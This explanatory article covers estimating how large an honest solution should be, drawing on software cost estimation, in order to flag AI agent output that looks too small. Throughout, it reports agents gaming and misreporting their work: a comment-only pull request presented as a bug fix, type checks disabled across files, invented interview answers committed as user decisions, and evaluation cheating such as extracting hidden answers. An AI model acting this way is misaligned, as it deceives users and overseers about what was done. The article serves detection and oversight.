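# Expected-effort priors: using estimates of task size to flag agent work that looks too small

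## What it means for an agent not to have done the work

An expected-effort prior is an estimate of how large an honest solution to a task should be, made before seeing the solution. Strictly speaking, it is a probability distribution, so a developer who expects a bug fix to change about forty lines also has some sense of how unlikely a fix of ten lines or two lines would be. The methods for making such estimates come from software cost estimation, the branch of software engineering that forecasts how much code and labour a project will need. Applying them to AI agents is newer. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a file editor and a command line. It can report a task as finished when it isn't, so delivering much less than the task seemed to require is a reason to check its work more closely.

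Agents that write software usually deliver a diff (or patch), the set of lines they added, changed or deleted. On a shared code base, the diff normally arrives in a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review with a description. Output size is how much the agent delivered, usually counted in changed lines, files or separate edits. Process effort is how much the agent did to produce it, counted in steps, time, reasoning or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The two can differ greatly. An agent may spend an hour hunting a bug and then change one character, or produce a thousand lines in a single step. Measuring process effort requires the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls and their results. Output size is appealing mainly because measuring it requires only the diff.

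### A pull request with nothing in it

In early April 2026 an agent opened a pull request on CleverAgents, a software project in which AI agents write and review much of the code. The task was to fix a bug in a command that registers new entries by name. If a name was already in use, the command should have stopped with an error unless the user had added an `--update` flag. Instead it overwrote the old entry every time, because the function accepted the flag but never used it. According to the reviews in CleverAgents' *fix(v3.7.0): resolve issue #1500*, the agent's entire diff was one comment line, labeled as the fix for that issue.

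The reviewers, which were also agents, saw this easily. Each of the first three listed the same missing pieces: a check for an existing entry, an error message and exit code, the flag passed on to the function that writes the entry, and tests for the three possible cases. The problem was how much reviewing it took. CleverAgents' *chore(agents): improve ca-subtask-loop* (2026), the pull request that later changed the process, counts eight separate reviews of that one comment. It also reports that the change had passed all five of the project's automated quality gates: a style check, a type check, unit tests, integration tests and a measure of how much of the code the tests exercise. It explains that all five gates check the quality of code and none checks whether any code was written.

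However, the first automated run listed on the comment-only pull request shows the style check, the type check and both sets of tests failing, and the coverage measurement skipped. The earlier account may describe a different run, since the project's agents run the gates while they work and the server runs its own checks once a pull request is open. A comment cannot make a type check or a unit test pass or fail, so those failures most likely came from the surrounding code. Either way, the gates' results did not depend on whether the agent had fixed the bug.

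The project responded by setting a minimum size for code changes. CleverAgents (2026) now instructs the agent in charge of each subtask to check its diff after writing the code and before writing the tests. The agent counts the added and deleted lines, excluding comments, blank lines, whitespace changes and unused imports. If fewer than three functional lines remain, it discards the attempt before any gate runs or any reviewer sees it. It then records the reason and starts again, moving up to a more capable and expensive model as attempts fail.

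This rule is a simple and sensible guard against comment-only changes, but it is crude. One of the bots that approved it noted that a genuine one-line fix would fail, because it counts as two functional lines, one deleted and one added. The bot approved the rule anyway, reasoning that it is pseudocode in a prompt and the agent reading it can use judgement. Earlier reviews of the same change had called the threshold conservative and assumed that legitimate small fixes would pass. Under the same instructions, the agent must never give up on a subtask, so if it applied the rule literally, it would send a correct one-line fix back through the loop until some model made it longer. The step also relies on plain `git diff`, which omits changes already staged for commit, as the reviews point out, and also omits new files not yet added to version control. A feature built entirely in new files could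 therefore register as an empty diff.

The deeper limitation of a three-line floor is that it is the same for a spelling correction and a new payment system. Because it ignores the task, it has to be very low to avoid rejecting honest small changes. CleverAgents' *fix(actors): enforce --update flag in agents actor add*, a later pull request for the same behaviour, changed the command's source file and added two new test files with four test scenarios. Someone who had expected roughly that much work beforehand would have found a complete submission of ten lines in one file suspicious, even though it clears the floor. An expected-effort prior replaces the fixed floor with a distribution that depends on the task. A result that falls far enough below that distribution is flagged for a closer look, but the flag does not establish that the agent faked anything.

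### Which kinds of undone work are small

For this kind of check, an agent has not done the work when it reports a task as finished but the result lacks what the task asked for. An agent that reports being stuck hasn't done the work either, but no detector is needed because the agent has already disclosed it.

A size check can catch an agent's failure to do the work only when that failure leaves a small diff. Which failures do so is inferred here from what each kind omits, not measured. The extreme case is a diff that is empty or contains only comments. A stub, which is a function with the right name and inputs whose body does nothing or returns a fixed value, is usually small too, because most of the missing lines belong in the body. The diff is also usually small when an agent writes tests for a feature but never writes the feature. The more of a task an agent leaves undone, the smaller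 the diff. If the task was to convert ten files and the agent converted two, the diff will be much smaller than expected, but if it converted nine, the shortfall will be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between programmers' solutions.

Whether a change looks too small can depend on whether it is measured in files or in lines per file. In one real session from 2026, an agent with type errors to fix considered whether to repair them or turn off the checks. It then wrote a loop that added a line disabling type checks to the top of the TypeScript files in two directories. The change was broad in the number of files it touched, but it added only one line to each.

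Hard-coded answers don't always make an agent's output small. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than fifteen applications with the November 2025 versions of five coding tools and sorted the hundreds of failures into nine patterns. In one of its examples, a journal application had a button that should have produced a summary of the day's entry. The agent had used a placeholder where the key for an outside service belonged, so the call failed and the user got a stock sentence about having had a good day. The agent had written the button, the call and the fallback, so adding the missing key would barely change the line count. In other cases, a hard-coded answer replaces a long calculation with a single line, which does make the output small.

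Agents also write flawed code that is as long as expected or longer, which a check for small outputs will miss. DAPLab describes a shopping cart that should have taken ten per cent off any order above forty dollars; the agent might instead discount each item above forty dollars. The two versions are about the same length. DAPLab also found agents adding error handling that kept an application running but hid the failure from the user, which made the code longer. In one case, an agent wrote out an algorithm for comparing two strings when it could have imported a library that does it, so the worse solution was the larger one.

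Reward hacking spans these kinds. It means scoring well on a check without doing the task the check is meant to measure. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that the freedom to run code gives agents many ways to solve an evaluation task that its designers did not intend, and cites cases in which models altered the tests or the scoring code, or obtained an existing answer. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) calls much the same thing cheating, which it defines in its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. Neither method necessarily produces a small output. A copied answer is as long as the original, so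 it looks as large as an honest solution should.

### How often it happens

The evidence from ordinary use concerns what agents claim about their work. In 2026 a research team looked for overselling in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from the team's own use. The team defined overselling as leaving the user with a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the transcript supported, and found severe cases in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

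Claude Opus 5, a language model, judged the sessions using a written rubric. It collected the agent's claims about what it had done or verified, then searched the transcript for evidence behind each one. A claim counted against the agent if the evidence contradicted it, or if the agent said something worked without having tried it. A caveat excused the agent only if it named the specific gap. A case counted as severe only if it was flagrant, such as an invented test result, or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued the opposite side of every severe case and could overturn the finding. The researchers had revised the rubric after reading flagged cases from 100 randomly chosen sessions and comparing the judge's answers with a small set they had labelled by hand.

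One of the severe cases shows that overselling may have little to do with size. A planning agent had to interview the user and write down the answers for other agents to follow. Its question tool was broken, and all sixteen questions came back blank. The agent made up an answer to each, recorded them in a file as the user's decisions, and committed the file. It listed a dozen specific product decisions, about as many as a real interview would have produced.

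The 1.8% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of tasks left undone. It includes sessions in which the agent did the main job but misreported something else, and sessions in which it corrected a false claim a few messages later, because the rubric judged each session by its worst moment. It excludes every case below the severe threshold, and the judge was told to answer no when severity was in doubt. The judge also saw only the transcript, not the full code base, and the team found omissions much harder to spot than active misbehaviour. The researchers saw agents that seemed to avoid attempting a task, which is the kind of neglect a size check is supposed to find, but they decided against measuring laziness because neglect was so hard to prove.

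Evaluations on hard tasks show much worse behaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises its study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes apparently successful runs on long tasks in which the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. Overall, it found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or to appear to complete them.

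METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much cheating can distort a measurement. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard set-up. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR scored cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours when it scored them as successes. When METR discarded those attempts, several of the most informative long tasks had no data left, which means every attempt on those tasks had involved cheating. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability.

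Much of the gap between these results and 1.8% comes from differences in what was counted. The session study covers everyday requests, many of them easy, and counts cases where the agent seriously misled someone. METR's report covers runs that appeared to succeed on long tasks, where an agent that cannot do the work honestly has the most to gain from a shortcut. Because those runs were selected for apparent success, they include disguised failures. An evaluation also has a scoring system to exploit, which most everyday requests lack, and METR knows its own tasks well enough to recognise an exploit that a judge with only a transcript might miss. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change the rate. So no single base rate, meaning the share of results in which the work was not done, applies across settings. Two per cent is a reasonable order of magnitude for serious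 misreporting in everyday coding, but the risk may be many times higher for long tasks at the edge of a model's ability.

Neither body of evidence includes the size of the outputs. We don't yet know how strongly an unexpectedly small output indicates undone work, because that depends on how often undone work produces small outputs compared with how often finished work does.

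## How software cost estimation predicts the size of a task

Software engineers have been forecasting the cost of programs for more than half a century. Most of their methods help managers set budgets and deadlines, so they usually estimate labour. Checking whether an agent's diff is too small instead requires an expected number of changed lines or files, estimated from the task description alone. Some families of methods come much closer to providing that number than others.

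| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Usable before any code exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric models (COCOMO) | Code size, plus ratings of the product and the team | Person-months | Only with a separate estimate of size |
| Functional size (function points, COSMIC) | A specification with countable inputs, outputs and stored data | Functional size, convertible to lines | Yes, if the specification is detailed |
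| Analogy | The new task and records of finished ones | Whatever the records hold: hours, points or lines | Yes, if there is a history |
| Expert judgement | The description and the estimator's experience | Usually hours | Yes |
| Story points | The description and the team's earlier stories | A number on the team's own scale | Yes, but the number needs conversion |

### COCOMO runs from size to effort

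A parametric model is a formula whose constants come from fitting data on past projects. The best known is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the American engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 after studying 63 projects at the aerospace company TRW. For a small team doing familiar work, its basic form is:

effort = 2.4 × KLOC^1.05

Effort is in person-months and KLOC is thousands of lines of code. For a program of 10,000 lines, 10^1.05 is about 11.2, and multiplying by 2.4 gives about 27 person-months. The exponent is slightly above 1 because larger projects need proportionally more effort for communication and for fitting the parts together.

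For a change of 120 lines, 0.12^1.05 is about 0.108, which gives 0.26 person-months. COCOMO counts 152 working hours in a person-month, so the estimate is about 39 hours. That is 20 minutes per line, not much less than the 25 minutes per line for the large program. The figure is high because a project's effort includes much more than writing code. According to the Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), which describes the model's successor, implementation takes 34% of the effort in a typical construction phase, and most of the rest goes to assessment, design, management and requirements. A single ticket in an existing code base needs only a little of this other work. In addition, the smallest project in Boehm's study had about 2,000 lines, so a 120-line change is far outside the data behind the formula.

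COCOMO II, fitted to 161 projects, is more flexible:

effort = 2.94 × KLOC^E × (the product of 17 effort multipliers)

The multipliers represent things like the required reliability and the programmers' ability. The exponent E is 0.91 plus a hundredth of the sum of five scale factors, which include the team's cohesion and how familiar the kind of product is. For a project of 100,000 lines, the scale factors alone can move the estimate from 194 to 832 person-months. Size is still the most significant input, and someone has to supply it, so COCOMO doesn't provide the size estimate that a size check needs. The Center for Software Engineering recommends historical data as the best source for it or, failing that, asking experts for the likely, lowest and highest sizes.

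Running the formula backwards to predict size from effort works badly. Suppose a developer thinks a ticket will take one eight-hour day, or 0.053 person-months. Solving the basic formula for size gives 26 lines. If a genuine solution needs 150 lines, an agent that delivered 30 would appear to have done more than enough. Also, unless size and effort correlate perfectly, inverting the curve that best predicts effort from size does not give the best prediction of size from effort.

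Lines of code may not correlate well with effort. *OSS effort estimation using software features similarity and developer activity-based metrics* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.065 between lines modified in open-source repositories and development effort, compared with 0.799 for development time. The 0.065 figure probably understates the connection, since it measures only a straight-line relationship and a few enormous repositories could dominate it. But hours per line clearly depend on how people produce the code. The Center for Software Engineering cites a conversion project in which software translated 80% of the code. The project took 35 person-months, while COCOMO had predicted 152.

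### Counting functions instead of lines

Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced function points in 1979 to measure a program by what it does for its users. An analyst can count them from a specification, before anyone has chosen how to write the code. COCOMO II uses a simplified version, in which the analyst counts five kinds of item: inputs, outputs, inquiries (requests that get an immediate answer), files the system maintains, and files it shares with other systems. The analyst rates each item's complexity as low, average or high, depending on how many data fields and files it involves. Each item then gets a weight based on its kind and rating, from 3 for a low-complexity input to 15 for a high-complexity file that the system maintains. The sum of the weights is the number of unadjusted function points.

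Suppose the task is to add a form that stores customer complaints and a page that looks one up. The analyst might count one simple internal file (7 points), one average input (4) and one simple inquiry (3), for a total of 14. The manual's conversion table gives 53 lines of Java or 128 lines of C per function point, so the expected size is 742 lines in Java or 1,792 in C. A size check must likewise estimate lines of code from a task description. The conversion rates come from a 1996 source and predate most frameworks programmers now use, and the manual advises organisations to work out their own.

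Function points are much less useful for repairs. In the CleverAgents bug, the command already accepted a name and an `--update` flag, so the fix added no input, output or file, and a strict count of new functions would be zero. Counting every function the repair touches overestimates its size instead. In some very large COBOL programs, the Center for Software Engineering found only two or three changed lines for each function point touched, compared with 91 lines per function point in new development. Applying the new-development rate to those repairs would give estimates 30 to 45 times too large, and nearly every honest repair would look suspiciously small.

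COSMIC, a later method that became the international standard ISO 19761, handles small changes better. It assigns one point to each movement of data into or out of the software, or to or from storage. An analyst can measure a change by counting only the movements it adds, alters or removes. The CleverAgents repair might count as two, one for reading the existing entry and one for sending back an error. In *Effort Estimation with Story Points and COSMIC Function Points*, Commeyne, Abran and Djouab argue that COSMIC gives an explicit size that organisations can compare across projects, unlike story points. However, counting takes work that few teams will do for a two-sentence ticket, and converting two COSMIC points into lines of code requires local data.

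The estimate and the measurement need to use the same counting rule, whatever the estimation method. COCOMO II sizes a maintenance change by adding the new and modified code and ignoring deletions. A diff counts a modified line twice, once as a deletion and once as an addition, so the same edit can count as one line in the estimate and two in the measurement.

### Analogy and expert judgement

Estimation by analogy predicts the effort a new task will take from similar finished tasks, called the reference class. The estimator compares tasks by features such as type, affected component and the wording of the description, then takes the average or median of the recorded effort for the most similar ones. The method can predict any measure of effort in the records. In many code bases each closed ticket links to the diff that closed it, so a team can predict lines of code directly from past diffs,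 without estimating hours first. The variation among the similar tasks also gives a rough idea of the uncertainty, which an expected-effort prior needs as much as the central estimate. These advantages make analogy the most promising of the traditional methods for a size check.

The estimate depends on what counts as similar. *Agile Story-Point Estimation* (Maha, Rahman and Roy, 2026) gives an example from the Spring XD project, where the new task was to update a library called spring-data-hadoop. The paper's system found three earlier updates of the same library. The team had rated them at 8, 3 and 1 story points, even though the three updates look like an ideal reference class.

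Most organisations estimate the size of a task by asking someone experienced. Magne Jørgensen's 2007 review found little support for the idea that formal models do better. It covered sixteen studies that compared experts with models, and the experts were more accurate on average in ten of them. One likely reason is that an expert can use facts that a model has no input for, such as the poor state of a particular module.

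Experts tend to underestimate effort and to be too sure of their estimates. In surveys that Jørgensen and colleagues reviewed, the average overrun was about 30%, with no sign of improvement over the years. When software professionals give a range that they are 90% certain will contain the actual effort, it does so only 60 to 70% of the time. These findings concern hours and may not carry over exactly to lines of code. If they do, a size check based on uncorrected expert estimates would be too lenient because its central value would be too low, but it would also allow too little room below that value for honest solutions.

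Jørgensen also found anchoring in his experiments, which is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number the estimator has already seen. Developers who first heard a low figure from a customer gave lower estimates and tended not to notice the influence. This is a good reason to set the expected size before anyone looks at the agent's output, because a reviewer who has just read a twelve-line diff will find it hard to judge how long it should have been.

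### Story points

Teams that use agile methods, which divide a project into short cycles of work, usually estimate in story points. A story is a small piece of functionality described in a sentence or two, and its points express the effort it needs relative to the team's other stories. In Planning Poker, a common way of assigning points, each developer privately picks a card from a series such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20. Everyone reveals their card at once, the people with the highest and lowest numbers explain their estimates, and the team repeats the vote until it agrees.

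Story points are useful for a size check because many projects record them before anyone writes the code. But one team may give three points to a story that another team would give eight, and the number combines the amount of work with its difficulty and risk. A story might get eight points because nobody understands the code it affects, and then need only four changed lines.

Story points are not even a reliable guide to how long a task takes. In *On the Relationship Between Story Points and Development Effort in Agile Open-Source Software*, Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro compared points with development time for 37,440 stories from 37 open-source projects. Averaged over three measures of correlation, the relationship was strong in only 7% of the projects, medium in 58% and low in 35%. They also judged that 78% of the stories were misestimated, because the time they took was out of proportion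 to their points. Some of this mismatch is probably due to noise in the issue-tracker data, since the recorded development time can include days when nobody worked on the task.

Using story points to predict lines or hours therefore requires a conversion fitted to the team. *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software that agents write, predicts tokens by multiplying the story points by a calibrated number of tokens per point and then by a complexity weight. Lines could replace tokens in the same formula, but a complex story usually has more points already, so the weight risks counting its complexity twice. A single rate also assumes that an eight-point story is exactly four times the size of a two-point story, which a scale of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 was never meant to guarantee. It is safer to estimate by analogy, using points as the measure of similarity, and to predict the size of the next three-point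 story from the distribution of lines changed in the team's finished three-point stories.

### Measuring how wrong an estimate is

For many years, researchers judged estimation methods by the mean magnitude of relative error, or MMRE. They took the absolute difference between the actual and estimated effort for each task, divided it by the actual effort, and averaged the results. They often also reported PRED(25), the percentage of estimates within 25% of the actual effort.

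Choosing an estimation method by its MMRE favours methods that guess low, because the relative error of an underestimate can never exceed 1, while that of an overestimate has no limit. If a task took 100 hours, an estimate of 10 hours has a relative error of 0.9 and an estimate of 1,000 hours has a relative error of 9, though both are wrong by a factor of ten. If the sizes of similar tasks have a median of 100 lines and typically vary by a factor of two in either direction, the single guess with the lowest expected MMRE is about 62 lines. A size check based on this low guess would miss some half-finished work.

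Martin Shepperd and Steve MacDonell made the case against MMRE in 2012, when they re-examined published comparisons of estimation methods and concluded that the original conclusions were unsafe. They proposed Standardized Accuracy (SA) instead:

SA = (1 − MAE / MAE of random guessing) × 100

MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction. Random guessing means giving each task the actual value of another task picked at random. A perfect method has an SA of 100, a method no better than guessing has an SA of 0, and one worse than guessing has a negative SA.

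Absolute errors treat overestimates and underestimates alike, but they let the largest tasks dominate, even though an error of 50 lines matters far less for a change of 2,000 lines than for a change of 20. Estimators therefore usually work with logarithms, which turn ratios into differences, so estimates of half and twice the actual size count as equally large errors for a task of any size. Task sizes can't be negative and a few are far larger than the rest, but their logarithms often roughly follow a bell curve. If a developer expects 40 lines and typical errors are a factor of two, about two-thirds of honest solutions should have between 20 and 80 lines, and about 95% between 10 and 160.

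In COCOMO II's own calibration method, an organisation takes the natural logarithm of the actual effort on each of its past projects, subtracts the logarithm of the effort that the formula gives without its constant, and averages the differences. In the Center for Software Engineering's worked example, which uses eight invented projects, the average is 0.96. Raising e to that power gives a local constant of 2.62 in place of the standard 2.94. The spread of the differences is just as useful for an expected-effort prior, because it indicates how far a new project's actual effort is likely to be from the estimate.

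Logarithms also make it easy to correct experts' overconfident estimates. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a fix will take between 20 and 80 lines, a factor of two on either side of 40. If such ranges contain the actual value only 65% of the time, and the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the range has to be about 1.76 times wider on that scale to contain the actual value 90% of the time. The corrected range is about 12 to 136 lines. A result of 15 lines would look suspicious against the original range but falls inside the corrected one.

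### How well machines estimate story points

Most research on automatic estimation for single tasks tries to predict story points from an issue's title and description. The correct answer is the number the team assigned, not the hours or lines of code the issue eventually required, so a perfect score would mean the software had reproduced the team's judgement, including its mistakes.

Choetkiertikul, Dam, Tran and colleagues collected the usual test data, 23,313 issues from 16 open-source projects, for *A deep learning model for estimating story points* (2016). They trained a neural network called Deep-SE on these issues and reported that it beat simple baselines on every project. One baseline gave every new issue the project's median number of points, regardless of what the issue said.

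Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro (2022) repeated the experiment in *Agile Effort Estimation*, and most of this advantage disappeared. They traced the difference to a likely fault in how the original code calculated the baselines' errors. Deep-SE had a lower mean error than the median on only 8 of the 16 projects, and the improvement was statistically significant on 4. On a newer collection of 31,960 issues from 26 projects, it was significantly better on another 4. In a second replication report (2022), the same team found a bug in GPT2SP, which uses an early GPT model, that may have inflated its published accuracy. With the bug fixed, GPT2SP significantly outperformed the median on 3 of 16 projects.

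Always guessing the median is harder to beat than it sounds, because most issues in a project have one of a few small values. On the Appcelerator Studio project, this guess has a Standardized Accuracy (SA) of 57, while GPT2SP has 50. An SA well above zero is therefore weak evidence that a system's estimates reflect anything about the individual task. For a size check, an estimator needs to beat the median, because otherwise it is no more useful than expecting the same size for every task. CleverAgents' three-line floor has the same weakness, though the median is a better-chosen number.

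Newer language models have not clearly solved the problem. Maha and colleagues gave a small Llama model the two to four most similar past issues from the same project and asked it for an estimate. Across 23 projects, its mean error ranged from less than one point to almost five. It beat older methods on some projects, but none of the differences was statistically significant, even though the comparison used the retrieval settings that had worked best for each group of projects.

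*Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models* (Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Four models estimated issues from the original 16 projects without seeing any examples. The correlation between their estimates and the teams' points (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no linear relationship) averaged 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.37 for Kimi K2, compared with 0.33 for the better of two systems trained on 80% of each project's data. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5 Nano were lower, at 0.24 and 0.25, although they ranked the issues slightly more accurately than the trained systems did.

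These scores could understate or overstate how well models estimate. The models date from 2025, two of them are budget versions, and the experiment limited the length of their answers, so stronger models with room to reason might do better. But the issues have been public for a decade, and some may have been in the models' training data. The study also could not compare the models with the median, because a constant guess has no correlation with anything. The models did better when they estimated issues one at a time than when they compared two directly. DeepSeek's separate estimates put 74% of pairs in the right order, but when asked which of the two issues had more points, it was right only 63% of the time.

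### Projects the estimator has not seen

Correlation ignores scale. If a model doubles every estimate, its correlation with the teams' points stays the same, but a size check based on those estimates would set the expected amount of work at twice what it should be. Bui, Dam and Hoda (2025) show how serious this can be in *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation*. They tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on four projects, before and after fine-tuning it (training it further) on each project's past stories. They reported the mean absolute error and PRED(50), the share of estimates within 50% of the team's figure.

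| Project | Stories | Mean error in points, before → after tuning | PRED(50), before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Management | 4,320 | 17.1 → 4.3 | 16% → 38% |
| Mesos | 414 | 7.4 → 1.2 | 11% → 75% |
| Talend Data Quality | 73 | 7.1 → 5.1 | 47% → 33% |
| Usergrid | 100 | 11.3 → 0.35 | 5% → 100% |

No story in Usergrid had more than eight points, so the untuned model's average error of 11.3 means its estimates were far too high. After tuning, its estimate for every test story was within 50% of the actual points. But Usergrid is a small project whose stories are mostly around three points, and Bui and colleagues did not include the median among their baselines, so it is hard to know how much the model had learned beyond the usual range. On Talend Data Quality, tuning reduced the mean error but also reduced the share of estimates within 50%.

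Training on a different project is a poor substitute for local data. When Tawosi and colleagues trained Deep-SE on Appcelerator Studio and tested it on Usergrid, its Standardized Accuracy was 1, about the same as random guessing. GPT2SP did better on that pair, but it significantly beat the median in only 5 of 16 transfers between projects. Even these results may overstate how well transfer works. Tawosi and colleagues found that in 11 of the 16 transfers, more than 97% of the training issues dated from after the target project had begun, so a team starting that project could not have used them.

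A few examples from the same project help a model estimate on that project's scale. When Shetty and colleagues added five of a project's own stories to the prompt, chosen to range from its smallest to its largest, DeepSeek's average correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.45. This change is easy to make, but it leaves most of the uncertainty. In a simple linear prediction, a correlation of 0.45 reduces the typical error by only about 11% compared with always guessing the project's average. An expected-effort prior that accurate would be almost as wide for a single task as the spread of all the project's tasks.

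## Calibrating the estimate for work done by AI agents

Cost estimation methods are based on records of human work. An agent may write more or fewer lines than a developer would for the same ticket, and the next version of its model may solve it differently again. Teams also give agents a different mix of tasks than their developers do themselves. A team therefore has to fit its estimates of expected size to the agent's own work before using them to judge the agent's output.

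### Task type outweighs the choice of agent

*WebCompass* (Lei, Che et al., 2026) asked language models to change existing websites. In edit tasks, the models had to add something new, such as a shopping cart or a sortable table. In repair tasks, they had to fix a defect the researchers had planted, such as overlapping text or a button that no longer responded. Depending on the model, the median edit changed between 646 and 1,976 lines, and the median repair between 16 and 19.

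Even the smallest median for edits is 34 times the largest median for repairs. A single prior for both might be centred on 130 lines, about midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary 17-line repair would then look like a stub, and an agent could leave out nine-tenths of a 1,000-line edit and still come close to the expected size.

The models differed much less from one another. Claude Opus wrote the largest edits, about three times the size of those from Google's Gemini models, with only a modest difference in quality. That gap still matters if a team fits its prior to Claude Opus and then switches to Gemini, because a complete edit would typically be a third of the expected size.

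In everyday work, the gap between agents looks smaller. *AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 1.8 million code changes that agents made in public projects between April and October 2025. The median change was 67 lines for OpenAI's Codex, 93 for Claude Code and 102 for Cursor. Some of this gap may come from the unit of counting, because the Codex figure covers whole pull requests and the other two cover single commits (saved steps, several of which can make up one pull request). Two older collections of human commits have medians of 4 and 7 lines, but they include only commits that changed a single file, so they are not evidence that agents write ten times as much as people.

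### Whether agents write more or less than people

Better comparisons of agents with people give conflicting results about whose changes are larger. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared 31,268 closed pull requests from five agents with 6,135 from people, all from the public AIDev collection. The median was 90 changed lines for agents and 88 for people, a difference that could easily be chance. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, used the same collection but kept only merged requests, and found that people's were larger. Their effect size implies that a random merged request from a person has more changed lines than a random one from an agent about two times in three. Pham and Ghaleb also cite an earlier study of Claude Code alone, in which the agent added more code than people did.

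The restriction to merged work may explain part of the disagreement, but Ogenrwot and Businge also added up the lines changed in every commit, so a line that a developer rewrote twice before merging counts more than once. People's pull requests typically contain more commits. The mix of tasks also differed, with new features making up 43% of agents' pull requests in Pham and Ghaleb's data and 28% of people's. If features need more code than fixes, agents' changes could be smaller within each type of task even with equal overall medians. These results don't support a fixed factor for converting human sizes into agent sizes.

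Running agents on tasks that already have a known solution removes the problem of the mix. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) reports results for six configurations on 2,487 Python tasks, where a configuration is a model plus its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages what it sees. The tasks came from five collections, including two of feature requests, FeatBench and FeatureBench. On the tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved, its patches tended to be larger than the reference solution in FeatBench, smaller in FeatureBench, and about equal in the other three. FeatBench gives the agent no hints about how to write the code. In FeatureBench, comments and documentation make up a third of the reference lines, and an agent may be able to leave them out and still pass the tests. The same agent can therefore look wordy or terse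 depending on the tickets and on what the reference solution includes.

Patch size also varied by configuration. Among successful patches, 17% of Haiku 4.5's touched about as many files as the reference, compared with 41% of Sonnet 4.6's and 54% of Opus 4.6's. For three Qwen models, 60 to 70% of successful patches touched more than twice as many files as the reference. Each configuration solved a different set of tasks, which may account for some of these gaps. Failed runs produced patches smaller than the reference more often than successful runs did, so an undersized patch is worth inspecting. But Shayanfar and colleagues propose no threshold for rejecting one, and advise teams to establish a separate baseline for each configuration they deploy.

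### Asking a language model for the estimate

A team with few finished tasks of the right kind can ask a language model to estimate the work from the ticket. Researchers have tested such estimates against both story points and hours of human labour.

Anthropic tested how well its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimates task times, using 1,000 tasks from JIRA, an issue tracker, for which developers had recorded both an estimate and the time they spent. The model was given only each ticket's title and description. The rank correlation between its estimates and the actual times, which measures how well the estimates put the tasks in order, was 0.44. The developers' estimates reached 0.50, although the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took.

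The gap between Claude and the developers is wider when the comparison includes how much the tasks differ in length. On the logarithms of the times, Claude's correlation was 0.46 and the developers' was 0.67. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Ten worked examples in the prompt raised its logarithmic correlation slightly, to 0.48, but lowered its rank correlation to 0.39. In a separate check on 1,800 chat conversations, Anthropic found that rewording the question made little difference, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions. This consistency doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, did better than Sonnet 4, so current models may do better still.

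Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found similar bunching when Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimated human time from descriptions of bug reports. On a set of security challenges called Cybench, the two models put the tasks in the right order but guessed too high. The alternative that Liu and colleagues propose does without a reader's estimate. It infers how long a task takes a person from which AI models can do it, using a formula from educational testing:

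P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. After estimating these values from many models' results, Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time on 170 METR tasks with known times. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26, and the line explained 81% of the variation. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the actual human time, but the researchers left out every task that no model had solved.

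The link between difficulty and time seems looser on a broader set of tasks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fitted difficulty in a similar way for 1,676 tasks and found a rank correlation of only 0.42 with human time. METR's tasks run from single computer operations to research engineering, and a range that wide makes a high correlation easier to get. Fitting difficulty this way requires many models to attempt a task first, so it can't supply a prior for a new ticket. It could help a team estimate human times for benchmark tasks that lack them.

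All these estimates are in hours, but a size check needs lines of code. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues with known fixes, gives a rough conversion. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, fixes that annotators expected to take under 15 minutes change 5 lines on average, compared with 14 lines for 15 minutes to an hour and 50 lines for one to four hours. The conversion is partly circular, because OpenAI's instructions to the annotators included a change of more than 100 lines in the example for the longest category, so a fix's size could have influenced its time estimate. Asking the model to estimate changed lines directly would avoid the conversion, but none of these studies tried it.

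### What compression does to a flag

A simple equation separates an estimator that is always too high from one whose estimates bunch together:

log(estimate) = α + β × log(actual)

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) calls β the compression exponent. If β is 1, the estimates grow in proportion to task size, even if every estimate is three times too high. If β is below 1, the estimates bunch towards the middle.

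Anthropic did not report this slope, so the following figures assume a β of 0.5. They describe a team whose typical task needs 100 lines and whose estimates are accurate for tasks of that size. The check flags any output smaller than a quarter of the estimate.

| Lines an honest solution needs | Estimate | Check flags anything below | Share of the work an agent must omit to raise a flag |
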